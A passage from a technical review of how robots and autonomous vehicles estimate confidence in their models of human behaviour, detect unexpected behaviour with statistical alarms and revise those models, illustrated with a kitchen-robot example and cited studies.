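estimated β = k / (2λ × (effort of the actual push − effort of the smallest push with the same effect))

The "effect" is the change in the model's features. Effort is the squared size of the push, λ is the weight on effort in the model, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Someone who wants the cup lower will push roughly straight down, so the two efforts are close and β is high. Someone who is turning the cup lowers it only by accident, and a much smaller push could have lowered it as far, so β is low.

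The researchers first collected corrections from 12 people whose aims they knew, to find the typical values of β when the model includes the relevant feature and when it doesn't. The robot uses these values to calculate the probability that it can explain a new correction, and learns less from the correction when that probability is low.

They then asked 12 participants to correct the arm in four tasks. The robot's model included the feature that needed correcting in only two of them. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the requested behaviour than one with a fixed β. When the feature was present, the two robots did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unwanted learning when the robot estimated β, including less need to undo their own corrections, but they didn't feel that this robot understood the task better.

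They were right, because the robot still could not learn to hold the cup upright. Its advantage was that it did not learn something false. That seems valuable in a home, where an owner might otherwise spend the afternoon correcting mistakes caused by earlier corrections.

The study also explains that a particular value of β means little on its own, because doubling every value in the model and halving β gives exactly the same predictions. If the drone's designers measured distance in centimetres instead of metres, they would need a β one hundredth as large for the same predictions. Bobu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the weights. Even so, a designer who wants β to trigger an alarm has to choose the threshold separately for each model.

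### Keeping a safety guarantee up to date

Neural networks that predict drivers do not usually include a β to estimate, so Nakamura and Bansal add one to their predictor, Trajectron++. The network gives an expected value for another driver's steering and acceleration, and a variance that describes how far the driver might deviate from it. They divide the variance by β, which can range from 0.03 to 1. At β = 1 the prediction is unchanged, and at β = 0.03 its standard deviation is 5.8 times as large. To estimate β, the car applies Bayes' rule to just the two extreme values and averages them, weighted by their probabilities.

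The car uses the widened prediction to work out every position the other vehicle could reach in the next three seconds, and plans to stay clear of all of them. Recomputing these positions whenever β changes would normally be too slow, so Nakamura and Bansal trained another network in advance to represent the sets of reachable positions for a range of predictions. Checking for a collision while driving then takes about 4 milliseconds.

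They tested the method on two scenes from a recorded driving dataset, with a simulated car approaching a junction at 21 metres per second. They chose a kind of scene that is rare in the data because they expected the predictor to do badly on it.

| Other driver | Distance from the stop line at which the car detected the danger, with β | Without β | Outcome without β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a U-turn from the far right lane | 52.5 m | 10.5 m | Collision |
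| Pulls out past a stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.8 m | Collision |

With β, the car stopped before the junction in both scenes. In the U-turn, the predictor wrongly predicted that the other vehicle would stay still or creep forwards, and lowering confidence in that prediction gained the car two seconds. Confidence recovered as the turn progressed and the predictions improved. Recovery took longer when the researchers set the lower limit for β closer to 1, presumably because the highest and lowest values of β then gave similar predictions, so each observation did less to distinguish between them.

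This was a small demonstration, and Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lower limit by hand on the same two scenes. The guarantee also covers only a limited range of driver behaviour. At full confidence, that range is the middle 7.5 per cent of the predicted distribution for each control. Even at the lowest confidence, it is about 41 per cent of the original distribution, so a driver could do something the network rated as fairly likely and still leave the range. The calculation partly compensates by assuming that the driver might hold the most extreme permitted steering or acceleration for the full three seconds. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) takes a related approach on motorways, and includes tests with recorded traffic and simulated vehicles cutting in.

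### When the person reacts to the robot

The drone's model assumes that the person ignores the drone, but drivers often make room for a merging car. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) models the other driver as either a follower, who adjusts to the car's plan, or a leader, who expects the car to adjust. The car estimates the driver's role and β together from the last few moments of driving.

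If the other driver behaves like a follower, β is high for that role, and the car can merge without guarding against every manoeuvre the driver could physically make. If the driver fits neither role, low values of β become more probable for both roles, and the car goes back to guarding against every physically possible manoeuvre. Tian and colleagues report that on recorded traffic this approach was less conservative than traditional methods, which always assume the worst case.

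Adding roles makes a low β more informative. If a kitchen robot's model assumed that people always ignore the robot, β would fall whenever someone stepped back to let its arm pass. If the model also included a follower role, for people who react to the robot, β would fall only when the step back made no sense as a reaction either.

Two simulation studies from 2026 look at people who adapt. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* deals with a person and a robot controlling the same machine. The robot estimates the person's level, which is the number of steps they take in reasoning about how each will respond to the other, and uses a forgetting factor to give recent behaviour more weight. When choosing its own action, it weighs every level by its probability rather than assuming the most likely one. But the list of levels, like a list of goals, may not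 include one that fits the person.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) simulates people who become cautious when they are unsure about the robot, and abruptly aggressive once it has been predictable for several steps. The robot has to track them with a simpler model that does not include these sudden changes. If real people behave like this, a long run of accurate predictions could help cause the change in behaviour that makes the predictions fail, which would give designers another reason to discount old evidence.

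### Running the method among several people

Fisac and colleagues tested one drone with one person. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) extended the approach to several robots and people, but the computation remained slow. Lu, Bui and colleagues write in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) that earlier real-world demonstrations used slow-moving robots and at most two people.

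Their own system replaces the full calculation with 8,192 simulated copies of the person. Each copy draws a β and a goal from the robot's current probabilities, then walks forwards, choosing each step at random according to the noisily rational formula. The person is likely to be where many copies end up. A graphics processor can move all the copies at once, so predicting one person's movement ten steps ahead takes 8 milliseconds. Lu and colleagues describe this as 300 times faster than an ordinary processor, but their comparison uses plain Python code. The gain over compiled code on the same processor is closer to 30 times, which still makes the method practical for a moving robot.

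They then drove a wheeled robot around a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room while people walked between randomly chosen destinations. With five people and 21 possible goals, the system made 11 predictions a second. With two people and eight goals, it made 45 a second, and the robot reached 1.1 metres per second, a little below walking pace.

The trials also exposed problems that a replayed recording would hide. With several people in the room, the predictions covered most of the free floor, and the robot became too cautious to move well. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding fast movements from the predictions for anyone the camera detected standing still. But such a person may set off suddenly, and the predictions now allow for this less than before.

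There were also near-misses, which the researchers attribute to errors in tracking people and to mismatches between the model and what people did. They do not report the number of near-misses or compare the system with one that uses a fixed β. People often changed course in response to the robot, which the model does not account for. The study is good evidence that the method can run fast enough among a small group, but it does not show how much estimating β improves safety there.

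### What a low β leaves open

A fall in β, like any other sign that a person has departed from the model, does not show why they did. Fisac and colleagues accept this limit because a robot can estimate a single number quickly from very little data. They also suggest treating a fall in β as a sign that the rest of the model needs re-examining. This seems a good approach for a robot that has to keep its distance from people, but it is less satisfactory for one that is supposed to help them, because the right help depends on the cause.

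A low β also doesn't distinguish an erratic person from a poor model. Bobu and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked people to guide the arm from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup close to the table. The model included distance from the table as a feature, and under its formula the best movement was to drop to table height at once and stay there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is smoother and more natural, so the robot could not clearly identify their preference from a single demonstration. The people weren't erratic and the model had the right feature, but its formula misdescribed how people lower a cup. Bobu and colleagues say their method can't separate a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people act.

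The robot is ignoring evidence that could help it tell the two cases apart, though it may not need to do so to avoid a collision, because it should allow for more movements in either case. Someone who steps at random will scatter their steps, while someone with a goal missing from the model will usually keep going the same way. At β = 0, ten door steps in a row would happen by chance only about once in 59,000 times, so after seeing them the robot should also doubt that the person is stepping at random. The two-value calculation can't represent that doubt. It makes β = 0 almost certain, because β = 2 explains the steps even worse.

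The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because β can stay high even when the model is wrong. The person in the kitchen may have meant to leave from the start and passed the kettle on the way, but their first two steps raised the robot's confidence in a model that did not include the door. Bobu and colleagues produced a similar result with people. They asked 12 participants to guide the cup so that it stayed away from their bodies, which the model did not account for. In one arrangement, β was correctly low for every explanation. When the participants started from a different position, some of their movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, which was in the model. The robot concluded from one of those demonstrations, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

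A richer model makes this kind of mistake more likely because it contains more explanations that could fit by accident. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem and say the robot needs more data, and more varied data, because a wrong explanation may fit a few demonstrations but is unlikely to fit many different ones. Their results give this some support. When they combined all 12 demonstrations from the misleading position, confidence in the laptop explanation was lower than it would have been if people had been protecting the laptop, though it was still the leading explanation. An arm that learns from its owner over several weeks could collect data that varied, but a robot watching a stranger cross the kitchen has only four steps to go on.

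## Setting an alarm for behaviour the model does not expect

A robot's predictions widen gradually as its confidence in the model falls, but some decisions are all-or-nothing. The kitchen robot either keeps filling the kettle or stops. To stop at the right moment, it needs an alarm, which is a rule for deciding from a stream of observations that the model no longer covers the person's behaviour. To build one, a designer chooses a score for how surprising each observation is, records that score during ordinary use, sets a threshold, and decides how much evidence the robot should accumulate before the alarm goes off.

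### Scoring surprise

The standard score, called surprise, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave an observation before it happened. If the kitchen robot treats the kettle as the person's known goal and keeps β at 2, a step towards the kettle has a surprise of 0.14, one towards the cupboard 2.14 and one towards the door 4.14. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the surprise of a whole walk is the sum of the surprises of its steps.

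Surprise can be high even when the model is right. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten destinations would give each of them a surprise of 2.30, more than the cupboard step's, yet none of the ten would be unexpected. The score is therefore more useful when compared with the average surprise for a person who follows the model exactly, which is 0.44 per step in the kitchen.

Some predictors output a path without probabilities. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) scores these by the distance between a nearby vehicle's predicted and actual positions. This works with any predictor because it requires no knowledge of the predictor's internals. But the score is delayed, because the error of a six-step forecast can't be calculated until the six steps have passed.

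### Why a single step makes a poor alarm

Suppose the robot checks the person once a second for eight hours, and ordinary behaviour exceeds the threshold in 1 per cent of checks. The robot would raise 288 false alarms in 28,800 checks, and people would probably switch the alarm off within a few hours.

In the kitchen, raising the threshold does not solve the problem. Someone who follows the model exactly steps towards the door about once in 63 steps, or about 457 times in eight hours at one step a second. No step is more surprising than that one, so an alarm with a higher threshold would never go off. Two door steps in a row are much better evidence than one, because someone who follows the model has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of taking both steps in a given pair towards the door.

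In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) used recorded traffic to measure the benefit of accumulating evidence. They shifted vehicles' recorded paths by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the predictor's error. They then tested how well different scores separated the altered cases from ordinary ones. The table gives the chance that an altered case scores higher than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

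| Method | Motorway | Mixed urban traffic | Dense urban traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score based on single moments | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Basic cumulative sum | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Guo and Su's method | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Accumulating evidence helped everywhere, but the result in the last row is weaker than it looks. With a threshold low enough to catch 95 per cent of the altered cases, Guo and Su's method also flagged 24 per cent of ordinary cases on the motorway and 39 per cent in dense traffic.

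Setting an alarm is difficult partly because prediction errors rise and fall even when nothing is wrong. Errors are small while cars follow each other and larger during merges or near crowds, so a stretch that is hard to predict can look like behaviour the model does not cover. Guo and Su compare pairs of consecutive errors with the pairs that occur in ordinary traffic, so that routine swings count as normal. Their method collects errors in blocks of 50 before it updates its running total. That might suit a long drive, but it may be too slow for a robot in a kitchen, which a person can cross in four steps.

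### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, comes from industrial quality control. It compares the model with an alternative description of the person, and keeps a running total of how much better the alternative explains what happened:

new total = the larger of 0 and [ old total + ln( P(step | alternative) / P(step | model) ) ]

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. In the kitchen example, the alternative to the model is a person who steps at random, taking each of the three possible steps with probability one third. The robot compared the same two descriptions, random steps (β = 0) and the model (β = 2), when it estimated its confidence in the model. A step towards the door adds ln(0.333 / 0.016), or 3.04, to the total. A step towards the cupboard adds 1.04, and a step towards the kettle subtracts 0.96. The table shows the results for two people with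 the threshold at 5.

| Step | Person who leaves | Total | Person who turns back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kettle | 0 | Kettle | 0 |
| 2 | Kettle | 0 | Kettle | 0 |
| 3 | Door | 3.04 | Door | 3.04 |
| 4 | Door | 6.09 (alarm) | Kettle | 2.09 |
| 5 | | | Kettle | 1.13 |
| 6 | | | Kettle | 0.18 |
| 7 | | | Kettle | 0 |

The floor at zero prevents a long run of expected behaviour from delaying the alarm, so two door steps are always enough to set it off. Without the floor, ten kettle steps would bring the total to −9.6, and the person would then have to take five door steps to set off the alarm.

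Guo and colleagues state the standard guarantee for this test. If the model describes ordinary behaviour correctly and the threshold is b, false alarms occur on average at most once every exp(b) checks. A threshold of 5 therefore guarantees an average of only 148 checks between false alarms. In the kitchen the actual average is about 700, which still means about 40 false alarms over eight hours of continuous walking. Guaranteeing an average of no more than one in those eight hours requires a threshold of 10.3, and the person who leaves then sets off the alarm on the fourth step towards the door instead of the second.

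That is a good trade-off, because the delay grows only in proportion to the threshold while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. A robot about to fill a kettle can probably wait two more steps, but an arm swinging towards the person may not be able to.

When the descriptions of the errors before and after the change are both exactly right, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay. Guo and colleagues tried the test on errors from two vehicle predictors, creating departures by slightly altering recorded paths. On one urban dataset, with every method set to the same false-alarm rate, the test took an average of 3 steps to detect a departure when given full descriptions and 8 when given only rough ones. A rule based on how far each error lay from the recent average took 15 steps, and a chi-square test, which compares observed and expected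 frequencies, took 50.

### When nobody knows what the departure will look like

Designers can seldom describe in advance how behaviour will depart from the model. Guo and colleagues suggest assuming that errors keep their usual pattern but grow by some minimum amount, set to the smallest change worth detecting. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the same method, and sets the threshold from the designer's required average time between false alarms.

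The test should not assume too large a change, because it may then miss a smaller one. In one demonstration, where the true change was 2.5 units, the test worked when it assumed a change of 1 and failed when it assumed 5 or 10. A test set to look for very large errors counts moderately large ones as evidence that nothing has changed. If the errors follow a bell curve, the test's total rises on average only when the true change is more than half the assumed one.

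The kitchen alarm has a similar blind spot. Suppose the person starts taking one step in three towards the cupboard and the other two towards the kettle. That is nearly three times as many cupboard steps as the model predicts, yet the total falls by 0.29 per step on average. A chance run of cupboard steps would eventually set off the alarm, but typically only after more than 100 steps.

A change of goal causes the opposite problem. If the robot assumes that the person's goal is the kettle, five steps in a row towards the cupboard set off the alarm, even though the model includes the cupboard as a goal. The robot should therefore score each step against its prediction averaged over all the listed goals, and use goal inference to handle the switch. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot built to detect such switches. Most of the paper's evidence comes from simulated people. In one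 cooking trial, a researcher switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait, and an ordinary Bayesian method did not infer the new goal until the final step.

### Setting the threshold from recorded visits

The guarantee for the cumulative-sum test assumes that the model is right about ordinary behaviour and that steps are independent once the goal is known. But people's unlikely steps come in clusters, for example when they go round a chair. Conformal prediction avoids both assumptions by setting the threshold from recorded scores.

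Suppose the designer records 99 ordinary visits to the kitchen and gives each visit one score, such as the highest value the running total reached. For an error rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores. In general it is the k-th smallest of N scores, where

k = (1 − error rate) × (N + 1), rounded up

If the next visit is also ordinary, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the other 99. It exceeds the 95th smallest only if it is in one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5 per cent. With 20 visits a day, that is one false alarm a day on average. The rule requires at least 19 recorded visits for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, 99 for 1 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent.

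This relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new scores would not change their joint probability. Single steps don't meet this condition, because each step depends on the one before. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, had the same problem with a robot's predictions of its surroundings. They calibrated on whole recorded runs, using one high value from each run as its score, and assumed only that the runs were independent and came from the same source.

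A departure breaks the condition, since it is by definition unlike the recorded visits. The 5 per cent therefore limits false alarms but not missed departures. Seo and colleagues accept this because they have no examples of departures to calibrate on. They add that the robot can reliably treat anything above the threshold as unfamiliar, since ordinary data rarely exceed it, but that doesn't follow if departures are even rarer. Suppose 1 visit in 100 contains a departure and the alarm catches every one. If it also sounds on 5 per cent of the other visits, only about one alarm in six would signal a real departure.

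The recorded visits can also contain the behaviour the alarm is meant to catch. Visits end with the person leaving the kitchen, so most of the 99 recordings would end with several steps towards the door. The 95th smallest score would then be too high for such steps to set off the alarm. A designer who looked at the recordings first would see that the model needs the door as a goal, and that no choice of threshold can fix this omission.

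Ordinary behaviour also changes over time, for instance when a new cook moves in or evening light makes the camera less accurate. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction therefore adjust the threshold after each score, raising it by 0.95 of some small amount if the score was above it and lowering it by 0.05 of that amount if the score was below. If the threshold stays within limits, the rises and falls must roughly balance, so about 5 per cent of scores exceed it in the long run, however behaviour changes.

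This recovers the average false-alarm rate but gives no guarantee for any particular visit. It also raises the threshold while the person is departing from the model. If they keep doing the unexpected thing, the robot eventually treats it as normal, though its model is as wrong as before. One safeguard would be to move the threshold only between visits, and only after someone has checked the visits that set off the alarm.

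### Detectors for learned predictors

Surprise can be measured only after the person has acted, so a neural network also needs a separate detector that estimates in advance whether the network's training covers the current situation.

One kind measures disagreement. The designer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points. They tend to agree where the data are plentiful and to diverge where there are none. What matters is how far the networks differ from each other, and not how unsure each one is. If two networks both give the kettle and the cupboard a probability of one half, they agree that the person's choice is open. If one gives the kettle 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05, at least one of them does not know. The following quantity separates the two cases:

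disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

In both cases the average prediction is half and half, with an entropy (the measure of spread) of 0.69. In the first case each network's entropy is also 0.69, so the disagreement is zero. In the second case each network's entropy is 0.20, which leaves a disagreement of 0.49.

The other kind of detector measures familiarity, or how close the situation is to the training data. Seo and colleagues compared the two kinds in a simulation where a car had to stay out of a region that none of its 1,000 training runs had entered. They used each detector to train a safety monitor and counted how many positions the monitor classified correctly.

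| Detector | Safe positions recognised | Unsafe positions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 93% | 95% |
| Familiarity of the situation and the car's action together | 98% | 87% |
| Familiarity of the predicted situation alone | 99% | 56% |
| Disagreement, threshold raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |
| Disagreement, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |

The last two rows show that a small increase in the threshold had a worse effect than replacing the detector, so calibrating the threshold deserves at least as much care as choosing the method.

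The result in the third row is poor because, when the simulated car entered the unknown region, the predictive model showed it jumping back to a familiar place, so the prediction looked normal. A detector for a user model should therefore examine the network's inputs as well as its outputs. However, Seo and colleagues were modelling a robot's surroundings, so their figures may not apply to people. They also caution that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

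Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain why with the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. The detector may misread a Chinese sign because it was built only for European ones, a rare European sign because the training images include too few examples, or another European sign because the network failed to learn it despite plentiful examples. A check for disagreement between networks, or for familiarity, has a good chance of exposing the Chinese sign and the rare one. The familiarity check will miss the sign the network failed to learn, because it looks like the training data, and the disagreement check will miss it if all the networks fail in the same way.

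Models that predict human behaviour can have the same kind of gap, and only comparing their predictions with what the person then does will reveal it. This is a reason to use an early detector together with a surprise score.

### Alarms that count only the errors that affect the plan

Many mispredictions are harmless. If the kitchen robot is idle, whether the person goes to the kettle or leaves doesn't affect its task. If the robot is about to fill the kettle, the same two steps toward the door make filling it a nuisance worth −2 instead of help worth 1.

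Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built an alarm for prediction errors that make the vehicle's plan worse. Suppose an autonomous car expects a neighbouring car to stay in its lane. The alarm should go off if the neighbour turns into the autonomous car's lane, but not if it turns the other way, because the plan is then no worse even though the prediction was just as wrong.

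The alarm uses a cost, a number that rises as things get worse for the autonomous car, for example as other vehicles come closer. The planner already samples possible futures from the predictor, so the alarm calculates the cost of each and compares these costs with the one that actually occurs. It goes off when the actual cost is at least as high as nearly all the predicted ones. The check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

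Farid and colleagues also derive limits on the alarm's errors. Suppose the alarm goes off only when the real cost exceeds all of 60 sampled costs. The chance of a false alarm, in which the real cost is not in the top 5 per cent of the predictor's own range, is then at most 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6 per cent. In their analysis the limits on false alarms and misses always add up to 100 per cent, so the limit on misses is 95.4 per cent, which is too high to be useful. They report that both kinds of error were low in their experiments.

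Even with a perfect predictor, the real cost would exceed all 60 sampled costs in about one check in 61. At one check a second, that is about 470 false alarms in eight hours, so a plan-relevant alarm, too, has to accumulate evidence across checks.

In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024), Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy judge a misprediction by regret, which is how much better the robot could have done had it known what people would do. They calculate the probability that the robot's planner would have given each action, based on what the people actually did. Regret is the probability of the best action minus the probability of the action the robot took.

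Measuring regret with probabilities puts different situations on one scale. In one simulated scene, a car expected a stopped truck to move off, changed lanes and crashed. In another, a car swerved too hard at a junction. Measured in the planner's raw reward, the two mistakes looked about equally bad, at 11.4 and 11.7, but their regret scores were 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve. Calculating regret requires hindsight, so it suits a review of the day's recordings better than a live alarm.

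Total prediction error can fail to reveal the failures that matter most. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes a simulated agent whose model had noise only in the quantity that determined which of two goals was active. The agent walked into a hazard in 35 of 240 runs and ran out of time in 8 more, but total error did not distinguish these runs from the successful ones.

A robot that relies only on plan-relevant alarms ignores errors that do not affect its current plan. Those errors may matter under a later plan, and they are evidence about the model even if they never do. The robot can record every error for a later revision of the model, and interrupt its work only for those that affect the plan.

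### A test with partners that change their behaviour

*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detecting a change in a partner's behaviour makes shared work safer. Two simulated robot arms shared a workspace of 60 by 40 centimetres. One picked up and placed objects, while its partner followed one of four scripts: helping, competing for the object, getting in the way or doing almost nothing. The partner switched to a different script at a random step between 30 and 100 of each 200-step episode. The researchers ran 1,200 episodes in total, across five random seeds.

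Without detection, the first arm kept to a fixed strategy and had 2.34 collisions per episode after the switch. With detection, the average across methods was 1.11. A "collision" here means that the arms' working ends came within 10 centimetres of each other, so the count includes near misses.

Naik and colleagues also measured how often each method detected the switch within a given number of steps, each lasting 50 milliseconds.

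| Method | Detected within 3 steps | Detected within 5 steps | Collisions after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA-ToM, the researchers' own network | 85.7% | 100% | 1.01 |
| Mamba, a general sequence network | 85.0% | 100% | 1.11 |
| Transformer, a general sequence network | 82.5% | 100% | 1.29 |
| LIAM, a network that infers the partner's intentions | 62.4% | 100% | 0.99 |
| BOCPD, a Bayesian test for sudden changes | 58.1% | 100% | 1.06 |
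| GRU, an older sequence network | 33.2% | 100% | 1.15 |
| BToM, a Bayesian theory-of-mind model | 30.4% | 100% | 1.20 |

With a tolerance of five steps, the methods perform equally well, but with a tolerance of three, the best finds nearly three times as many switches as the worst. The ranking therefore depends on a difference in tolerance of a tenth of a second. Detection speed also made little difference to safety in these episodes. LIAM had the fewest collisions despite missing more than a third of the switches at the stricter tolerance, and an arm that was told the exact moment of the switch had 1.07 collisions, about the same as the rest.

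The reported delays are hard to reconcile with the table. In the table, GRU detected every switch within five steps, but Naik and colleagues write that a quarter of its detections took six steps or more. They also report average delays of 10 to 12 steps for all these methods. The figures may come from different ways of running the test, but the exact percentages deserve some caution until that is clear.

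A larger problem is that detection did not reduce collisions in a second experiment, which used 300-step episodes and ten repetitions. The arm without detection had 2.4 collisions after the switch, compared with 2.6 for UA-ToM, 3.4 for LIAM and 3.5 for Mamba. Even the arm that was given the moment of the switch had 2.6. Only a version given the partner's script did better, with 2.1. The paper does not comment on why the benefit from the first experiment is missing here. Collisions did halve in one set-up, but that is not yet good evidence that detection makes shared work safer in general.

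UA-ToM offers some support for using surprise as a signal. It combines a running summary of the partner's behaviour, a look back at recent observations, stored examples of each script, and the error in its prediction of the partner's next movement. Removing the prediction error hurt detection far more than removing any other part, though the researchers ran that comparison only once. In a cooking game with discrete moves, the look back at recent observations mattered more than the prediction error.

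No people took part in the study. The detectors had trained on the same four scripts that the partner followed, so the study tests how quickly a system recognises a switch between known kinds of behaviour. It is harder to detect when a person does something the model has no category for.

Tests with people add another difficulty, because no script records when a person's behaviour changed. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), participants assembled objects with a robot, and the researchers recorded abnormal behaviour by hand. Two observers could easily disagree by more than a tenth of a second about when a change began, which would be enough to change the ranking in the table.

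## Finding the cause and revising the model

An alarm in the kitchen does not show why the observed behaviour does not fit the model. The person may be leaving, stepping round a spill or making way for the robot's arm, or the camera may have put them in the wrong place. These causes require different changes, and some require no change to the user model.

### Sensors, model or world

In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha and colleagues propose an architecture for resolving such cases. The system's model of the world predicts what each sensor should report next, and the sensor software returns the difference between the prediction and the actual reading. Perception software usually works in the opposite direction, building a description of the world from sensor readings. In a car, the model predicts where the lane markings will appear in the next camera image, which also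 helps the vision software find them. The system sends any large difference, or surprise, to a slower level that can reason from general knowledge.

Suppose a car is behind a van on a motorway. As the car gets closer, its camera software relabels the van as a bicycle, because the van's rear doors have a picture of a bicycle on them. The slower level has a rule that bicycles are not allowed on this road, so it keeps the van in the model.

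Jha and colleagues list three possible responses to a surprise: adjusting the sensors, the model or the world. The choice depends largely on how widely the errors are spread. If only one sensor's readings differ from the prediction, the system ignores that sensor for a while and relies on the others. If the errors persist or affect every sensor of one kind, the cause may be faulty hardware or something like fog, and the system looks for a substitute. For example, it might work out where the lanes are from the movements of neighbouring cars. If the readings of many different sensors differ from their predictions, the world has probably not developed as the model predicted, so the model has to change. Adjusting the world includes moving within it, as when a car with dazzled cameras changes lanes into the shade of a truck.

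The kitchen robot could apply the same test by comparing its camera with a laser scanner. If both show the person walking to the door, the camera is probably working and the robot should check its user model. The robot could also move to where it can see the floor behind the counter.

This approach fails when a fault affects both the predictions and the sensor readings. Jha and colleagues give the example of a car that cannot detect red cars. Its model contains no red cars, so it predicts none. Its sensors also detect none, so there is no error until the collision. A kitchen robot would have the same problem if its tracking software assigned every step to the nearest listed destination. It would record steps towards the door as steps towards the kettle or cupboard, and the alarm would not go off. Designers have to find such faults during development.

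The slower level is also meant to prevent surprises. It can add a vehicle that might be hidden behind a truck, with a low probability, or allow for more movements from a driver who probably can't see the car. Jha and colleagues argue that these additions only make the system more cautious, so mistakes in them cannot make the model less safe. That seems right for hidden vehicles, but not for every revision of a user model. Adding a new goal takes probability away from the old ones, so a robot that becomes confident that someone is leaving may treat the space beside the kettle as free.

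The 2020 paper is conceptual and has no case study. In slides from 2022, Jha and colleagues still say the architecture needs experimental validation, though they mention some early results.

### Telling the causes apart

In *Detecting Changes in Mental Models during Interaction*, Wu, Zhang and Jokinen describe a warehouse worker called Harry, who uses a scanner to identify the contents of boxes. Harry can read ultrasound but not radio frequencies. One day he scans for radio frequencies. If he pressed the wrong button, the scanner should warn him. If he has learned to read them, the warning is a nuisance, and the scanner will keep repeating it until its model of Harry changes.

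A single action rarely settles such a question, but what happens before and afterwards often helps. An engineer might start from signs like these:

| Cause | Sign that separates it from the others | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | One sensor disagrees with the rest, or the person seems to jump across the room | Ignore that sensor for a while |
| Slip | The person stops, goes back or undoes the action, and the old goal predicts well again | Keep the model, and help if the mistake matters |
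| False belief | The steps would make sense if something had not moved, and the person was away when it did | Update the estimate of what they believe, and tell them what moved |
| Unknown goal | The steps keep heading for the same unlisted place | Add the goal |
| Unseen obstacle | The person goes round one spot and then resumes, and other people do the same | Mark the spot as possibly blocked, and look again |
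| Lasting change of habit or health | A similar shift appears over many visits, such as slower walking to every goal | Re-estimate from recent visits, and ask about it |
| A different person | Many habits differ at once, from the start of the visit | Switch to a general model or to that person's own |
| A person adapting to or testing the robot | The departures happen when the robot moves and stop when it keeps still | Keep still and compare, then model what the person expects of the robot |

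Some of these signs take much longer to appear than others. The robot can compare two sensors immediately, but it may need weeks to recognise a change in health. After one door step, nearly every cause in the table is still possible.

Slips are especially easy to confuse with new goals because the noisily rational model treats each bad step as an independent error, while real mistakes often come from a bad plan that produces a series of wrong steps. For example, someone who has misjudged which way round the table is clear may walk several steps before turning back. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) therefore model a person who plans imperfectly and replans along the way. The robot infers the plan as well as the goal, and extends its guesses about the plan as new actions arrive. In their experiments, this method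 inferred goals more accurately than standard Bayesian methods, including from attempts that failed or involved backtracking. A robot that used it would have less reason to infer a new goal from every mistake.

### Adding the door to the list

Some revisions require more from the robot and the person than others. Re-estimating the numbers in a model needs only observations the robot already has. Adding a goal requires a candidate goal and a planner that can work out the steps towards it. Adding a feature, such as the angle of a cup, usually requires the person's help. Changing the model's structure, such as which quantities influence which, can affect every prediction. It makes sense to try these revisions in that order, as long as the robot checks whether each one has worked before trying the next.

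The kitchen robot re-estimates β and the probability of each goal after every step. Between visits, it can also count how often this person goes to the cupboard and measure how fast they walk. These updates are enough for many changes of habit, but they don't help when the person heads for the door, because no value of β makes a step towards the door more probable than one third while the door is missing from the robot's list of goals.

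The robot therefore needs a new goal. It could infer one from where the person ended up, or choose one from a list that a language model wrote in advance. *NOPA* (2023) describes a home assistant that uses a neural network to propose goals and inverse planning to reject those that don't fit the person's actions.

Suppose the robot adds the goal "leave" with a starting probability of 0.05 and splits the remaining 0.95 evenly between the kettle and the cupboard. For someone who is leaving, a step towards the door has value 0 and the other two steps each have value −2. With β = 2, they step towards the door with probability 0.965 and in each of the other directions with probability 0.018. The table shows the probability of "leave" under two assumptions. In the first, the goal is fixed for the whole visit. In the second, the person has a 0.25 chance after each step of choosing a goal again, using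 the starting probabilities.

| Observed step | Probability of "leave", goal fixed | Probability of "leave", goal can change |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Kettle | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Kettle | 0.00004 | 0.0004 |
| Door | 0.003 | 0.44 |
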